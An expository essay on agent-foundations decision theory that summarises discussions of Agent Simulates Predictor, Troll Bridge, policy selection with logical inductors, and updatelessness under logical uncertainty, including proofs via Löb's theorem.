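An agent that calculates the digit before choosing its policy misses a reward in a case that never happened. An agent can also actually lose money by calculating too much. The standard example is a variant of Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick made famous in 1969.

The computer scientist Aaronson describes the usual version of Newcomb's problem in *Dude, it's like you read my mind*. A predictor puts two opaque boxes on a table. One holds $1,000. The other, the large box, holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take the large box alone ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). The predictor has already guessed which the agent will do. It put the million in the large box if it expected one-boxing and left the box empty if it expected two-boxing. It has played hundreds of times and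 has never been wrong.

| | Agent takes one box | Agent takes both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Omega predicted one box | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Omega predicted both boxes | $0 | $1,000 |

The argument for two-boxing is that the contents are already fixed, and two-boxing brings $1,000 more in each row of the table. A friend who could see inside the large box would advise taking both, whatever was in it. The argument for one-boxing is that one-boxers leave with $1,000,000 and two-boxers with $1,000. If Omega predicts correctly with probability *a*, the expected payoff is 1,000,000*a* dollars for one-boxing and 1,000 + 1,000,000(1 − *a*) dollars for two-boxing, so one-boxing has the higher expected payoff when *a* is above 50.05 per cent. Evidential decision theory recommends one-boxing and causal decision theory recommends two-boxing.

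An updateless agent normally takes one box. It has nothing to observe before it chooses, so its policy is a single action. If Omega predicts by working out what the agent's program returns, the agent's choice of output also determines the prediction.

### An agent that can calculate the prediction

Gary Drescher devised a version, known as Agent Simulates Predictor, in which this reasoning fails. *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* quotes his description, in which Omega relies on a general understanding of the agent's decision theory and how much computing power it has, instead of simulating the agent in detail. The agent follows updateless decision theory and has enough computing power to simulate Omega completely.

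The agent therefore begins by running Omega's program and learns what Omega predicted. It then gives that prediction a probability of one, whether it supposes that it will take one box or both. The agent takes both boxes whatever the simulation returned, because it expects $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000 if the result was "one box", and $1,000 instead of nothing if the result was "both boxes".

Omega lacks the computing power to repeat the agent's simulation, but it can still predict the agent's choice. It knows that the agent will run the simulation and act on the result, and it can follow the argument in the last paragraph, which concludes that the agent will two-box whatever the result is. So Omega predicts two-boxing and leaves the large box empty. The agent's simulation correctly shows that the large box is empty, and the agent takes both boxes and gets $1,000. A weaker agent that could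 not simulate Omega would have taken one box and received $1 million.

Updateless decision theory does not protect the agent here, because UDT 1.0 and 1.1 ignore only what the agent has observed, and the agent learned the prediction by calculating it.

Omega reached its prediction by considering how the agent reasons, so the agent is wrong to treat the prediction as a fact independent of its own reasoning. If the agent had been disposed to disregard the simulation and take one box, Omega could have deduced that instead.

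The agent also cannot profit by outwitting Omega. It could work out the prediction and do the opposite, making Omega wrong every time. But an Omega that fills the box only when it is confident that the agent will one-box would leave the box empty for such an agent. The agent would then defy the prediction by taking only the empty box, and get nothing.

One participant in the LessWrong discussion *Is Agent Simulates Predictor a "fair" problem?* believed that Drescher had distilled the case from a problem about bargaining, much as Newcomb's problem distils the Prisoner's Dilemma. Another did not find it odd that better prediction can harm an agent, because in some games a player that becomes too rational gives the other players a reason to remove it.

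### The problem in terms of proofs

Vladimir Slepnev turned Drescher's description into a formal model in 2011. *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* analyzes a similar model and a second one in which the agent succeeds. Both models use two standard systems of axioms, Peano arithmetic (PA) and ZFC. PA covers the whole numbers. ZFC, the usual foundation for set theory, is stronger and can prove that everything PA proves is true.

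The two players follow these rules, slightly simplified:

```
Agent:  look for a proof that some action brings $1,001,000,
           then for one that brings $1,000,000, then $1,000, then $0
        take the action named in the first proof found
        if there is no such proof, take both boxes

Omega:  look for a proof that the agent takes one box,
           or a proof that the agent takes both
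        fill the large box if the first proof found is of one-boxing
        otherwise leave it empty
```

The argument relies on one lemma. Take a program that returns either 1 or 2, and suppose that ZFC has a short proof that the program stops within *N* steps. Then ZFC also has a short proof that the program returns 1 if and only if PA proves that it returns 1. ZFC can prove that PA is sound, so if PA proves that the program returns 1, it does. Conversely, if the program returns 1, PA can prove this by checking each step of the run. That proof may be very long, but the lemma requires only that it exist.

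In the successful case, the agent searches ZFC proofs up to length *N* and Omega searches PA proofs of any length, so the agent has stronger axioms and Omega has more time. The agent cannot simulate Omega, but by the lemma it can prove that Omega will find a proof of one-boxing exactly when the agent takes one box. So it finds a proof that one-boxing brings $1,000,000. It finds no proof that an action brings $1,001,000. If it did, it would take that action and not receive that amount, and ZFC could then refute what it had proved. The agent therefore takes one box. Because its whole run is finite, Omega can verify it in PA and fills the box.

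Agent Simulates Predictor swaps the two roles. Omega now searches ZFC proofs up to length *N*, and the agent searches all PA proofs. Omega's run is now short enough for the agent to check step by step. If Omega fills the box, the agent can prove that two-boxing brings $1,001,000, and takes both boxes. If Omega leaves the box empty, the agent can prove that two-boxing brings $1,000 and cannot prove that anything brings more, so it still takes both. ZFC has short proofs of all this, so Omega proves that the agent will two-box, and leaves the box empty.

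An agent that looks through *all* the proofs in PA and then starts again must be able to complete an infinite search. *Agent Simulates Predictor using Second-Level Oracles* develops an idea of Jessica Taylor's and gives both players halting oracles. These are hypothetical devices that can determine whether a program will ever stop. The agent again succeeds in the first arrangement and fails in the second.

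A commenter on the proof-based version thought that the failing agent might be right to take both boxes, because its axioms are too weak to prove that Omega's axioms are consistent, and so it has no proof that Omega is reliable. But the commenter still worried that the agent proves that one-boxing would bring nothing and fails to prove that it would bring a million. This gives the agent a definite and misleading answer about what would happen if it took one box, whereas an agent that could prove neither statement would merely be ignorant.

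The agent might even prove that any chain of reasoning long enough to include Omega's calculation ends with $1,000. Proving this wouldn't help, because the agent's rule is to act on the best payment it can prove. To benefit, it would need to be able to ignore the proof about Omega after finding it.

### Letting Omega see the choice of policy

One way to do this is policy selection, in which the agent uses early beliefs to choose how it will act on later ones. Demski applies it to the problem in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*. He replaces the proofs with logical inductors, so he no longer has to give one player stronger axioms and the other more time. An inductor that runs for long enough learns to trust what stronger axioms prove, so the players need to differ only in how long they can run. The agent can run its market to day *n*, but Omega can run its own only to some earlier day.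 Omega might fill the large box if its price for "the agent takes one box" is at least 95 cents, which means an expectation of 95 per cent, or it might put in an amount proportional to the price.

Suppose the agent can reach day 1,048,576 and Omega can reach day 1,024. An agent that takes the best action according to its final prices will have calculated Omega's price long before its final day, and will take both boxes. Omega's inductor learns that such agents take both boxes, so the large box stays empty.

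A policy-selection agent that uses the base-2 logarithm chooses its program on day 20. It cannot yet calculate what Omega's market will show on day 1,024, so it can still treat the prediction as depending on its choice. Omega has plenty of time to repeat the agent's first 20 days and see which program the agent picks. If the agent picks the program that acts on the final prices, Omega will expect two-boxing and the agent will get $1,000. If it picks the program that always takes one box, Omega will expect one-boxing and the agent will get $1 million. If the agent's beliefs on day 20 are good enough to reflect this, it picks the one-boxing program.

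After that, the agent can safely simulate Omega. It will learn that the large box is full, as if the box were transparent, and will take only that box because its program requires it. The agent must not use the result to choose its program, but it can use it for anything else.

The method would fail if the agent chose its program on day 524,288 instead, because it would already have calculated Omega's price. Every program would then appear to face the same box, so the agent would pick one that takes both boxes. In counterlogical mugging the agent has to choose before it can calculate the digit, but here it has to choose early enough for Omega to follow the choice. The deadline therefore depends on Omega's computing power. If Omega had very little, the agent would have to choose while its beliefs were still poor.

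How Omega fills the box also affects which program is best. With the 95 per cent cutoff, the agent does slightly better by taking one box with a probability just above 95 per cent, and both boxes otherwise, than by always taking one box. The large box is then always full, and the agent gets an extra $1,000 nearly 5 per cent of the time, which raises the average to about $1,000,050. With proportional filling, if the agent takes one box with probability *p* and Omega estimates *p* correctly, the agent receives 1,000,000*p* + 1,000(1 − *p*) dollars on average. This rises with *p*, so the agent should always take one box.

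Demski's guarantee is again asymptotic. If the agent settles on one-boxing or two-boxing as *n* grows, Omega will eventually predict it correctly every time, but Omega may make many mistakes first.

### Why being predictable is enough

Here Omega reads part of the agent's reasoning, which it did not need to do in the mugging with an ordinary coin. Suppose that a second agent spends most of its million days on a calculation too hard for Omega, then takes one box if the result is even and both if it is odd. The result happens to be even, so this agent takes one box, just like the agent that decided on day 20. But if Omega cannot anticipate the result, it gives one-boxing a probability of about 50 per cent. Under the 95 per cent rule it leaves the large box empty, and the second agent gets nothing.

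In this problem, two procedures that lead to the same action can earn very different amounts. But Omega reads the agent's early reasoning only to predict its action, so any reasoning that makes one-boxing easy to predict will work. This differs from a problem that rewards the reasoning itself. The agent can therefore succeed with policy-level updatelessness, as long as it chooses its policy in the part of its reasoning that Omega can see.

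Omega might be able to predict the agent from its past choices, without reading its reasoning. A commenter in *Is Agent Simulates Predictor a "fair" problem?* imagines a long series of these games in which both players know the outcomes of all earlier games. A logical inductor that has repeatedly observed an agent taking one box will come to expect one-boxing, whatever the agent's source code.

Repetition also gives an ordinary updating agent a reason to take one box, because doing so now will make Omega fill the box next time. But if both players know which game is last, the agent has no future reward to protect in that game and takes both boxes, and Omega can foresee this. One-boxing in the second-to-last game then earns nothing in the last, and the same argument applies to each earlier game. Policy selection does not rely on future games, since Demski's agent cares only about the current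 problem.

Demski gives a related example in which the agent's existence depends on its policy. Someone wants an agent that plants flowers, writes its code with an unrelated set of goals, and runs the code only if examining it shows that the agent will predictably plant flowers. The agent loses something by planting, but never having existed would be worse. An agent that reasons from the fact that it exists has no reason to plant, so the creator would not run it. Policy selection handles the case if the agent chooses its policy before it has worked out whether it exists. That may be impossible to arrange, because it might seem reasonable to build axioms about itself into the agent or to feed it sense data from the start, and it could then infer its existence at once.

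### Who receives the gain

Agent Simulates Predictor and counterfactual mugging both seem to require an agent to ignore something it knows. But one-boxing in the first leaves the agent with a million dollars, while paying Omega after heads in the second leaves it $10 poorer. In *Two Types of Updatelessness*, Demski calls cases like Agent Simulates Predictor *all-upside*, because the deciding agent itself gains, and cases like counterfactual mugging *mixed-upside*, because the gain goes to possible selves that the deciding agent no longer believes in.

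An agent can be updateless in all-upside cases without being updateless in mixed-upside ones. Demski cites asymptotic decision theory, an earlier proposal, as an example. He thought it unlikely that any natural proposal would do the reverse. Policy selection handles both kinds of case to some extent, but he suggested that two separate mechanisms might work better, one that deals perfectly with all-upside cases and another that offers some weaker guarantee for the rest.

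A commenter disputed how Demski distinguished the two kinds of case, arguing that the gains go to different possible selves in both. Suppose an agent simulates Omega and finds that Omega predicted two-boxing. If the agent then takes one box, it gets nothing. The million goes to a different possible self, whose simulation returned "one box". The commenter argued that the real difference is whether the deciding self's existence depends on its choice. In counterfactual mugging, that self exists whether or not it pays, but in Agent Simulates Predictor it can "destroy the world" it is in by taking one box, since a reliable Omega would never have predicted two-boxing for an agent that takes one box.

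Demski accepted this and restated his distinction in terms of commitments. An agent that commits to one-boxing replaces a world in which it gets $1,000 with one in which it gets a million, which is an improvement whatever one's view. An agent that commits to paying in a mugging accepts a loss in one possible world for a gain in another, which is a gamble. He allowed that his distinction and the commenter's might not always match.

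The restated version depends on Omega being reliable. Suppose Omega is right only 80 per cent of the time. Committing to one-boxing is still much better, earning $800,000 on average against $201,000 for two-boxing. But one committed agent in five will simulate Omega, find that it wrongly predicted two-boxing, and have to give up $1,000 for the sake of possible selves that Omega predicted correctly. That agent is in much the same position as one that has seen the coin land heads. Demski's own version avoids this problem only in the long run, when Omega has stopped making mistakes.

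The distinction mattered to Demski because, under logical uncertainty, no stage of the agent's reasoning is clearly its real prior. Whether a gamble is worth taking depends on which stage the agent uses, but a choice that is an improvement under any probabilities is worth making regardless. He therefore thought, "roughly", that all-upside updatelessness was what people actually wanted, and that the mixed-upside kind "falls apart" under logical uncertainty.

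Another commenter objected that an agent cannot be updateless in only some cases. An agent using ordinary expected-value reasoning would accept an offer today to turn itself into one that will pay in a mugging tomorrow. An AI that lacked full updatelessness would therefore soon replace itself with one that had it, so the commenter saw little point in studying anything less. Demski answered that combining full updatelessness with logical induction was difficult at best and might be impossible. If it was impossible, researchers would have to find a way for an agent to remain content with its own decision rule without being fully updateless in mixed-upside cases, or give up that goal and look for another way to get the benefits they had wanted from it.

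In a later comment, Demski called the all-upside cases "updatelessness without uncertainty", because the agent only has to recognise the better strategy and has no trade-off to make. He still used the distinction in his thinking, but said it had not yet led to any significant results and that he did not know how to make the all-upside kind fit well with logical induction.

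## A bridge that is destroyed if the agent crosses for the wrong reason

In Agent Simulates Predictor, Omega reads part of the agent's reasoning, but only to predict which boxes the agent will take. In Troll Bridge, the payoff depends on the reasoning itself, so two agents who both cross can get different payoffs. An agent wants to cross a bridge, and a troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses for what Demski calls a "dumb reason". In one version the dumb reason is a random exploration step, and in another it is an inconsistency in the axioms the agent reasons from.

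Sam Eisenstat devised the problem in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, which doesn't mention a troll or a bridge. Demski's full write-up, *Troll Bridge* (2019), adds the story and credits Eisenstat with all the results. Alex Appel's *Passing Troll Bridge* (February 2018) attempts a solution. The payoffs differ between versions, but a safe crossing is always the best outcome and an explosion is always the worst. PA is Peano arithmetic, as in the proof-based version of Newcomb's problem.

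| Version | Safe crossing | Not crossing | Explosion | The troll acts if the agent crosses and |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eisenstat's original | 10 | 5 | 0 | PA is inconsistent |
| *Troll Bridge*, first version | +10 | 0 | −10 | PA is inconsistent |
| *Passing Troll Bridge* | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | it is exploring |

Eisenstat was arguing against Scott Garrabrant's conjecture about counterfactuals. To compare its options, an agent has to consider what would happen if it took an action that it won't take. Logic allows too many answers, because a false supposition implies anything. *Counterfactual Induction* summarises the conjecture as the claim that the real consequences of a supposition are those with short proofs. *Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* proposed an improved version, and Eisenstat found a counterexample to that as well.

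### Löb's theorem

In the first version, the agent crosses if it can prove in PA that crossing brings +10, and otherwise stays put. The troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent, meaning PA proves both a statement and its negation. Almost no mathematicians think PA is inconsistent, so the bridge looks safe.

But the agent cannot prove that it is safe. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that a consistent system of axioms like PA cannot prove its own consistency. Löb's theorem extends this result to any sentence S:

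```
If    PA proves "if PA proves S, then S is true",
then  PA proves S.
```

The statement in quotation marks expresses trust in PA's own proofs. By Löb's theorem, a consistent PA proves this statement only for sentences S that it can prove anyway.

The theorem follows from Gödel's. Suppose that PA proves the statement in quotation marks, and add the axiom "S is false" to PA. The enlarged system can then prove that PA does not prove S. But if PA does not prove S, denying S leads to no contradiction, so the enlarged system proves its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, the enlarged system must be inconsistent. Denying S therefore does lead to a contradiction, which means that PA proves S.

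### The proof that crossing is bad

Let S be the sentence "if the agent crosses, it gets −10". The argument against crossing runs as follows:

1. Suppose that PA proves S.
2. Suppose also that the agent crosses.
3. The agent crosses only if it has found a proof that crossing brings +10. So PA proves that crossing brings +10 as well as that it brings −10.
4. Crossing cannot bring both, so PA proves that the agent does not cross. But PA can also check that the agent's search succeeded, so it proves that the agent does cross. PA is therefore inconsistent.
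5. The troll blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
6. So if PA proves S, then S is true. PA itself can carry out steps 1 to 5, so PA proves "if PA proves S, then S is true".
7. By Löb's theorem, PA proves S.

PA therefore proves that crossing brings −10. If PA is consistent, it does not also prove that crossing brings +10, so the agent does not cross.

Demski's write-up takes the first two suppositions in the opposite order and applies Löb's theorem while still supposing that the agent crosses. A commenter pointed out that this is not valid in general. The order above avoids the problem because Löb's theorem is applied only after both suppositions have been dropped.

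Eisenstat also considers an agent that can search only proofs up to a certain length. The proof against crossing is still short, because its length grows only with the logarithm of the limit. Since the agent doesn't cross, PA can also prove that crossing would bring 10, but this proof must be longer than the limit, or the agent would have found it and crossed. Garrabrant's conjecture favours the short proof and so implies that crossing would have been a disaster. Eisenstat thinks it more natural to say that the agent would have received the 10.

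### An agent that weighs the risk

Demski accepts that an agent that needs proofs will stay put, since it cannot prove that the bridge is safe, but he objects to its certainty that the bridge would blow up if it crossed. An agent that uses probabilities ought to treat crossing as a calculated risk. If it gave PA a 1 per cent chance of being inconsistent, crossing would be worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 10 = 9.80.

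But Demski shows that such an agent can also refuse. His agent rates each action by its expected payoff conditional on taking it, which is undefined for an action with a probability of zero. He therefore adds a "chicken rule", under which the agent takes any action it gives a probability of zero. This rule also protects the agent from what Demski calls spurious proofs. If an agent could prove that it would not take some action, it could also prove that the action would have terrible results, and refuse for that reason. The chicken rule would make it take the action immediately, so a consistent agent never proves that it won't take an action.

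In this version, the troll blows up the bridge if the chicken rule is what makes the agent cross. The agent assigns probability one to everything provable. Suppose it is provable that crossing brings −10. The agent then expects −10 from crossing and 0 from staying, so only the chicken rule could make it cross. If it did cross, the troll would blow up the bridge, and crossing would bring −10. By Löb's theorem, it is therefore provable that crossing brings −10.

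The argument does not depend on the agent's estimate of the risk. Demski notes that the agent would stay even if an explosion reduced its utility by only 0.000001 and a safe crossing still added 10. Demski and colleagues mention another difficulty that Löb's theorem causes for agents that must prove things about their own actions, and credit Armstrong with noticing that agents that use probabilities avoid it. But using probabilities does not solve the bridge problem if the agent treats a proof as conclusive.

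A realistic agent does not know everything that is provable. Demski says the argument requires only that the agent accept the proofs it sees and eventually see this one. When a commenter doubted that Löb's theorem applied to such an agent, Demski cited Critch's *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), which gives a version for reasoners with limited memory and processing speed. He admitted that more assumptions were needed, because a limited search might miss the proof.

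An agent that never becomes certain might be safer. In a comment on *Musings on Exploration*, another post by Appel, Demski reports Eisenstat's observation that Löb's theorem fails if "PA proves S" becomes "S has a probability of at least 95 per cent". Unlike provability, a probability of 95 per cent can be lost when statements are combined. If A and "A implies B" are each 95 per cent likely, B may be only 90 per cent likely.

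### Why choosing a policy early does not help

Policy selection succeeded in the earlier problems because the agent chose its policy before it could calculate the digit or Omega's prediction. Here it would have to choose before finding the proof. Demski considers this in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, using a troll that acts on exploration rounds.

If the agent initially expects crossing to go badly, it crosses only on exploration rounds. The troll blows up the bridge each time, which seems to confirm the agent's beliefs. If it initially expects crossing to go well, it crosses safely on ordinary rounds, perhaps for a very long time. Then the early market comes to reflect the argument that if crossing is provably bad, the agent crosses only when exploring, so crossing is bad. From then on, the agent refuses to cross on every ordinary round, although all its earlier crossings on such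 rounds were safe.

Making *f*, the function that sets the day of the choice, grow more slowly only postpones this. In counterlogical mugging, later problems can use harder digits, so the early market can remain uncertain about them however long it runs. On the bridge, the same proof covers every sufficiently late round, so the early market will eventually find it if *f* keeps growing. If *f* stopped at a day before the market found the proof, the agent would never see it, but it would also choose all its policies with that day's beliefs.

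One commenter thought that an agent could get across by controlling what it thinks about. It would reason that it is generally sensible and so will probably be fine, then cross without thinking further. Demski replied that this assumes a solution to logical updatelessness, which he described as applying reasoning only as far as it is beneficial. That is procedure-level updatelessness, which policy selection does not provide. Because the proof is short, the agent would have to stop thinking very early, when its beliefs about which thoughts are harmful are still poor. It would also have no way to find out if it had wrongly avoided a useful line of thought.

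The commenter also suggested letting the agent think the harmful thought and then return to its earlier beliefs. Demski pointed out that an agent restored exactly to its earlier state would think the same thing again. It needs some note of what to avoid, and that note may contain the dangerous information. Forgetting can also harm the agent. Suppose Omega rewards one action and punishes all others, but only if the agent discovers this. An agent that discovers it and then forgets no longer knows which action earns the reward, but Omega will still punish it for choosing any other.

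### Two attempts to get across

Paul Christiano doubted Demski's original argument and suggested testing it on a market in which one trader starts with 90 per cent of the money and does all it can to make the agent cross. Demski answered that the trader would lose its influence as soon as crossing was proved to be bad, at least in a logical inductor that raises a sentence's price to a dollar when it proves that sentence.

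In a follow-up, *Passing Troll Bridge*, Appel agreed that an inductor with jumping prices probably fails, and he found a loophole that seems to make the standard inductor fail too. The standard rules limit how much a trader can lose. Once a sentence has a proof, buying its shares carries no risk, so even a tiny trader can buy enough of them to outweigh all the others. A proof that crossing is bad would then be enough to set the price, and Löb's theorem would apply.

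Appel therefore limits the number of shares each trader can move according to its wealth. He also adds a rich trader, the "enforcer", that buys shares in a successful crossing whenever they cost less than 51 cents. It spends more as the price falls, and would spend all its money by the time the price reached 50.5 cents. While the enforcer has money, the agent expects more from crossing than the 0.5 it would get for staying, so it crosses. Traders who bet against the enforcer usually lose. If one crossing in a hundred is an exploration step, a trader who sells at 51 cents loses 48 cents a share on average.

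The solution has several drawbacks. The altered market is not strictly a logical inductor, because some traders could exploit the gap between what it has proved and what its prices show, but Appel says that it keeps every good property proved in *Logical Induction*. He assumes that news of safe crossings does not arrive disproportionately late, and he relies on an unproved conjecture that the other traders will almost certainly never become as rich as the enforcer. Someone also has to add the enforcer to the market at the start and give it enough money. Appel called the construction "horribly hacky" and expected a true solution to do without exploration steps.

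In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), Demski objects to any solution that works by loosening the connection between beliefs and proofs. Tightening that connection improves the agent's beliefs, and it would be odd if better beliefs made the agent stop crossing. He wants an agent that fully accepts what it proves and still crosses.

Demski's proposal gives the agent two kinds of expectation. A conditional expectation is what the agent would expect on learning that it had crossed, and it must be consistent with proofs. The agent chooses using a counterfactual expectation, which comes from experience of crossing and similar actions. He argues that a bookmaker could exploit an agent whose two expectations differed, so he requires them to agree in situations that actually arise but allows them to differ in situations the agent only supposes.

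This blocks the argument at step 3. Suppose crossing is provably bad. The agent's conditional expectation for crossing is then low, but its counterfactual expectation may still be high, so it may cross because crossing looks like a good idea. The troll would then have no reason to act, so the supposition no longer leads to an explosion. Without that step, there is no proof that crossing is bad, so both expectations can remain at +10 and the agent crosses.

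Demski gives up the principle that what an agent expects would happen if it took an action must follow from what it can prove about that action. A troll could still punish agents for letting the two differ, but he thinks it would then be punishing every agent that does not follow evidential decision theory, and agents that do follow it don't cross anyway. He had not yet constructed such an agent, and he did not expect it to handle counterfactual mugging.

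### A mistake or a rigged problem

Eisenstat regards the argument against crossing as "causally backwards". The search for proofs causes the agent to cross, but the argument goes from the crossing back to what the search must have found. The inference is valid, and an observer who saw the agent step onto the bridge should make it. But Eisenstat denies that it shows what would happen if the agent crossed.

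Demski compares the agent to a chess player who sees that he can force checkmate in four moves by putting his queen in danger. The player reasons that only poor players endanger their queens and that poor players botch such attacks, so he decides against the move. A commenter defended this reasoning because a player whose recent moves have been foolish has reason to distrust his next ones. Demski agreed that the reasoning holds when the player has independent evidence that the move is foolish, but said it makes no sense when the move looks foolish only because the player expects to play badly afterward.

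The first commenter on *Troll Bridge* thought the refusal perfectly sane, because to cross, the agent must have proved that crossing is a good idea and therefore proved its own consistency, which only an inconsistent system can do. Demski reports that other supporters of proof-based decision theory consider the problem unfair, because they see nothing wrong with an agent thinking that its action controls whether PA is consistent. He accepts that the proof-based version may depend on this point, but finds the refusal much harder to defend in an agent that can weigh risks.

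In *Musings on Exploration*, Appel instead argues that the problem is "just an unfair environment", because experiments are how an agent learns what its actions cause, and a troll could defeat almost any method of learning by experiment. It could blow up the bridge whenever the agent acted at random or crossed mainly to gain information. A person might fail too, if the troll blew up the bridge whenever the person felt like trying something unusual. His own objection to exploration steps is that an agent that tries everything will eventually try something catastrophic.

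Appel's argument works best for agents that start out expecting crossing to go badly. Demski notes that a simple learning agent that starts out expecting crossing to go well, and does no logical reasoning, will keep crossing. Punishing exploration therefore cannot explain why a logical agent with a long record of safe crossings stops. Explaining that requires the proof, which depends on the chicken rule or something like it. Removing the rule would bring back spurious proofs, which Demski considers much more common than trolls. He also allows that Troll Bridge may be too hard to solve, in which case agents will have to remain vulnerable to it.

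## An agent that already knows the digit

Policy selection leads an agent to pay in a counterlogical mugging only if it chooses its policy before it can calculate the digit. *Doubts about Updatelessness* considers an agent that already knows the digit when the game begins. Omega then has to work out what the agent would have done if the digit had been different. The essay argues that this question has no clear answer, and gives this as the main reason to doubt that procedure-level updatelessness is achievable.

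### Beliefs that already contain the digits

The agent in the essay gets its beliefs from a universal inductor, a variant of the logical inductor. *Universal Inductors* introduced this variant in the hope of extending updateless decision theory to logical uncertainty. Unlike an ordinary logical inductor, a universal inductor receives no stream of theorems from a deductive process. At each stage *n* it has a probability distribution P_n over infinite strings of zeros and ones, and a program can compute the probability that the string begins with any given finite sequence. Each bit can stand for a sentence, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The probabilities must meet the same requirement as a logical inductor's prices.

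Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor conditioned on a list of additional sentences behaves as a logical inductor with those sentences as axioms. We can therefore condition a universal inductor on the theorems of PA to get beliefs about arithmetic, or on the theorems of ZFC to get beliefs about sets. The universal inductor before any conditioning seems to be the starting point an updateless agent needs, from before it had learned any mathematics.

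Distant digits of π show why it isn't. As *n* grows, the distributions approach a limit, P_∞. P_∞ gives every finite opening at least a fixed fraction of its probability under the universal semimeasure, a standard measure that favours strings that short programs can print. A short program can print the binary digits of π, so P_∞ gives the whole infinite expansion a positive probability.

Suppose this probability is one in a million. The probability of the first *N* digits of π falls as *N* grows, because more of the strings that differ from π are ruled out, but it never falls below one in a million. Once it has fallen to 1.01 in a million, strings that differ from π at a later digit make up less than 1 per cent of the remaining probability. An agent that conditions on those *N* digits is therefore more than 99 per cent sure of any later digit, however distant.

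*A Failed Attempt at Updatelessness Using Universal Inductors* explains why the original hope was mistaken. A universal inductor can be uncertain about which theory it is in, but an updateless agent needs to be uncertain about what a computation will output. A powerful universal inductor has good beliefs about the late bits of any string that begins like π, even without being conditioned on arithmetic. A commenter replied that complete theories were still a useful analogy, because asking what a halting oracle outputs is rather like asking what a long computation outputs.

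One reader of *Doubts about Updatelessness* objected that no inductor could predict a digit too distant to compute efficiently, and that counterlogical mugging was meant to be about questions the agent cannot answer in advance. This is correct at any finite stage, when the inductor can only assign such a digit a probability based on its long-run frequency. The essay's calculation uses the limit, which no machine can finish computing, but it also applies to any real agent that has had enough time to calculate the digit.

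### Paying only when the digit looks wrong

In the essay's version of the game, Omega asks the agent for $1 if a distant binary digit is 0. If the digit is 1, Omega gives the agent $2 if it would have paid had the digit been 0.

| Policy | Digit is 1 | Digit is 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pay if asked | +$2 | −$1 |
| Refuse if asked | $0 | $0 |

An agent that gives each digit a probability of one half averages the two columns. Paying is worth 50 cents and refusing is worth nothing, so it pays.

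An agent that knows the digit gives almost all the weight to one column. If the digit is 1, a policy of paying is worth nearly $2, so the agent adopts it. This costs the agent nothing, because Omega asks for money only when the digit is 0 and otherwise just predicts how the agent would respond. If the digit is 0, a policy of paying is worth nearly −$1, so the agent refuses and keeps its dollar.

The agent therefore pays when asked only if it knows its case is unreal. The essay describes this as bluffing Omega and calls it "the best outcome". If both digits are equally common over a long series of games, this agent averages $1 a game, twice as much as an agent that always pays.

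The bluff requires the agent to recognise the unreal case. It has to reason that its calculation will give 1 wherever it is run, so anyone who asks for money because the digit is 0 must be part of Omega's supposition. The essay raises the objection that if the digit had been 0, the agent's calculation would have given 0 too, and the agent would have noticed nothing odd. Whether the bluff works depends on how Omega carries out the supposition.

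### A false report and a false calculation

Omega might tell the agent that the digit is 0 without interfering with the agent's reasoning. A policy can cover this case because the agent can treat Omega's report and its own result as separate observations. When Omega reports a 0, the agent refuses to pay if it calculated a 0 and pays if it calculated a 1.

*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes a related game in which the false information is purely an input. The agent knows a random bit that the predictor does not know. It can take 5 or 10. If the bit is 1, it also gets a large reward, provided the predictor expects that it would have taken the 5 if the bit had been 0. The predictor knows exactly what the agent would do if it received a false value. With a reward of 100, the four policies have these average values:

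| Choice if the bit is 1 | Choice if the bit is 0 | Average value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 57.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 55 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 10 | 7.5 |

An agent that acts on the bit it has seen takes the 10 either way. If the bit is 0, no reward is at stake, and if the bit is 1, the agent cannot change what it would have done with a 0. The predictor predicts this, so the agent never gets the reward. An updateless agent chooses the first policy in the table.

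The post compares the game to keeping secrets. Someone with no secret may still refuse to answer questions, so that her silence will reveal nothing when she does have one. Refusing does her some social harm. The post also says that poker is all about hiding information in this way.

The agent can easily go back to its prior about the random bit, as it can with a coin. The post says that nobody knows how to do the same with a logical inductor, whose beliefs do not come from updating a fixed prior. *Pitfalls of Building UDT Agents* also says there is no satisfactory theory of computational uncertainty, and describes this as a problem for updateless decision theory as usually conceived.

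Omega's other option is to change the agent's calculation so that it gives 0. If the change is complete, the agent believes what it would believe if the digit really were 0.

| Situation | Omega reports | Agent calculates | Action of the agent that bluffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The digit is 0 | 0 | 0 | Refuses |
| The digit is 1, and Omega gives a false report | 0 | 1 | Pays |
| The digit is 1, and Omega also changes the calculation | 0 | 0 | Refuses |

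In the last row the agent loses the $2. No policy can treat this situation differently from the first, so the agent must either pay in both or refuse in both. The more serious difficulty is that the change may be incomplete. A policy assigns an action to each state of belief, but it does not determine which state the agent will be in after Omega has altered its reasoning.

### Why Omega cannot change just one digit

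Nesov's Omega performed this kind of surgery on a simple program, in which a single step worked out whether the digit was odd. An inductor has no such step, because it contains traders of every reasonably fast kind, and they can calculate the digit in many ways.

Some suppositions about mathematics make no sense for some programs. The essay's example is an agent that chooses its policy using the singular value decomposition, a standard way of breaking a matrix into simpler parts. We can't say what this agent would do if matrices had no such decomposition, because too much of how it works would have changed.

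Changing a single sum causes similar trouble. *Sketch Validity Criterion for Logical Counterfactuals* points out that setting 2 + 2 equal to 5 would alter basically every statement about addition. The rest of arithmetic still implies that 2 + 2 = 4, so 4 = 5. Subtracting 4 from both sides gives 0 = 1, and every whole number then equals every other. Mathematical facts therefore can't be changed one at a time, the way a single event can be changed while its background stays the same.

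A digit of π looks more isolated than 2 + 2, but the traders' methods link it to much else. One trader might add up the series 4 − 4/3 + 4/5 − 4/7 and so on, while another uses a different series with the same sum. If Omega changes the result of only one, the two traders disagree, and the inductor has evidence that something is wrong. The essay lists further possibilities:

- traders that use algorithms nobody has invented yet
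- traders that calculate on encrypted numbers, so that the digit never appears openly in their working
- traders that estimate the digits by random sampling
- traders that check their own operation and return an error if any bits have changed

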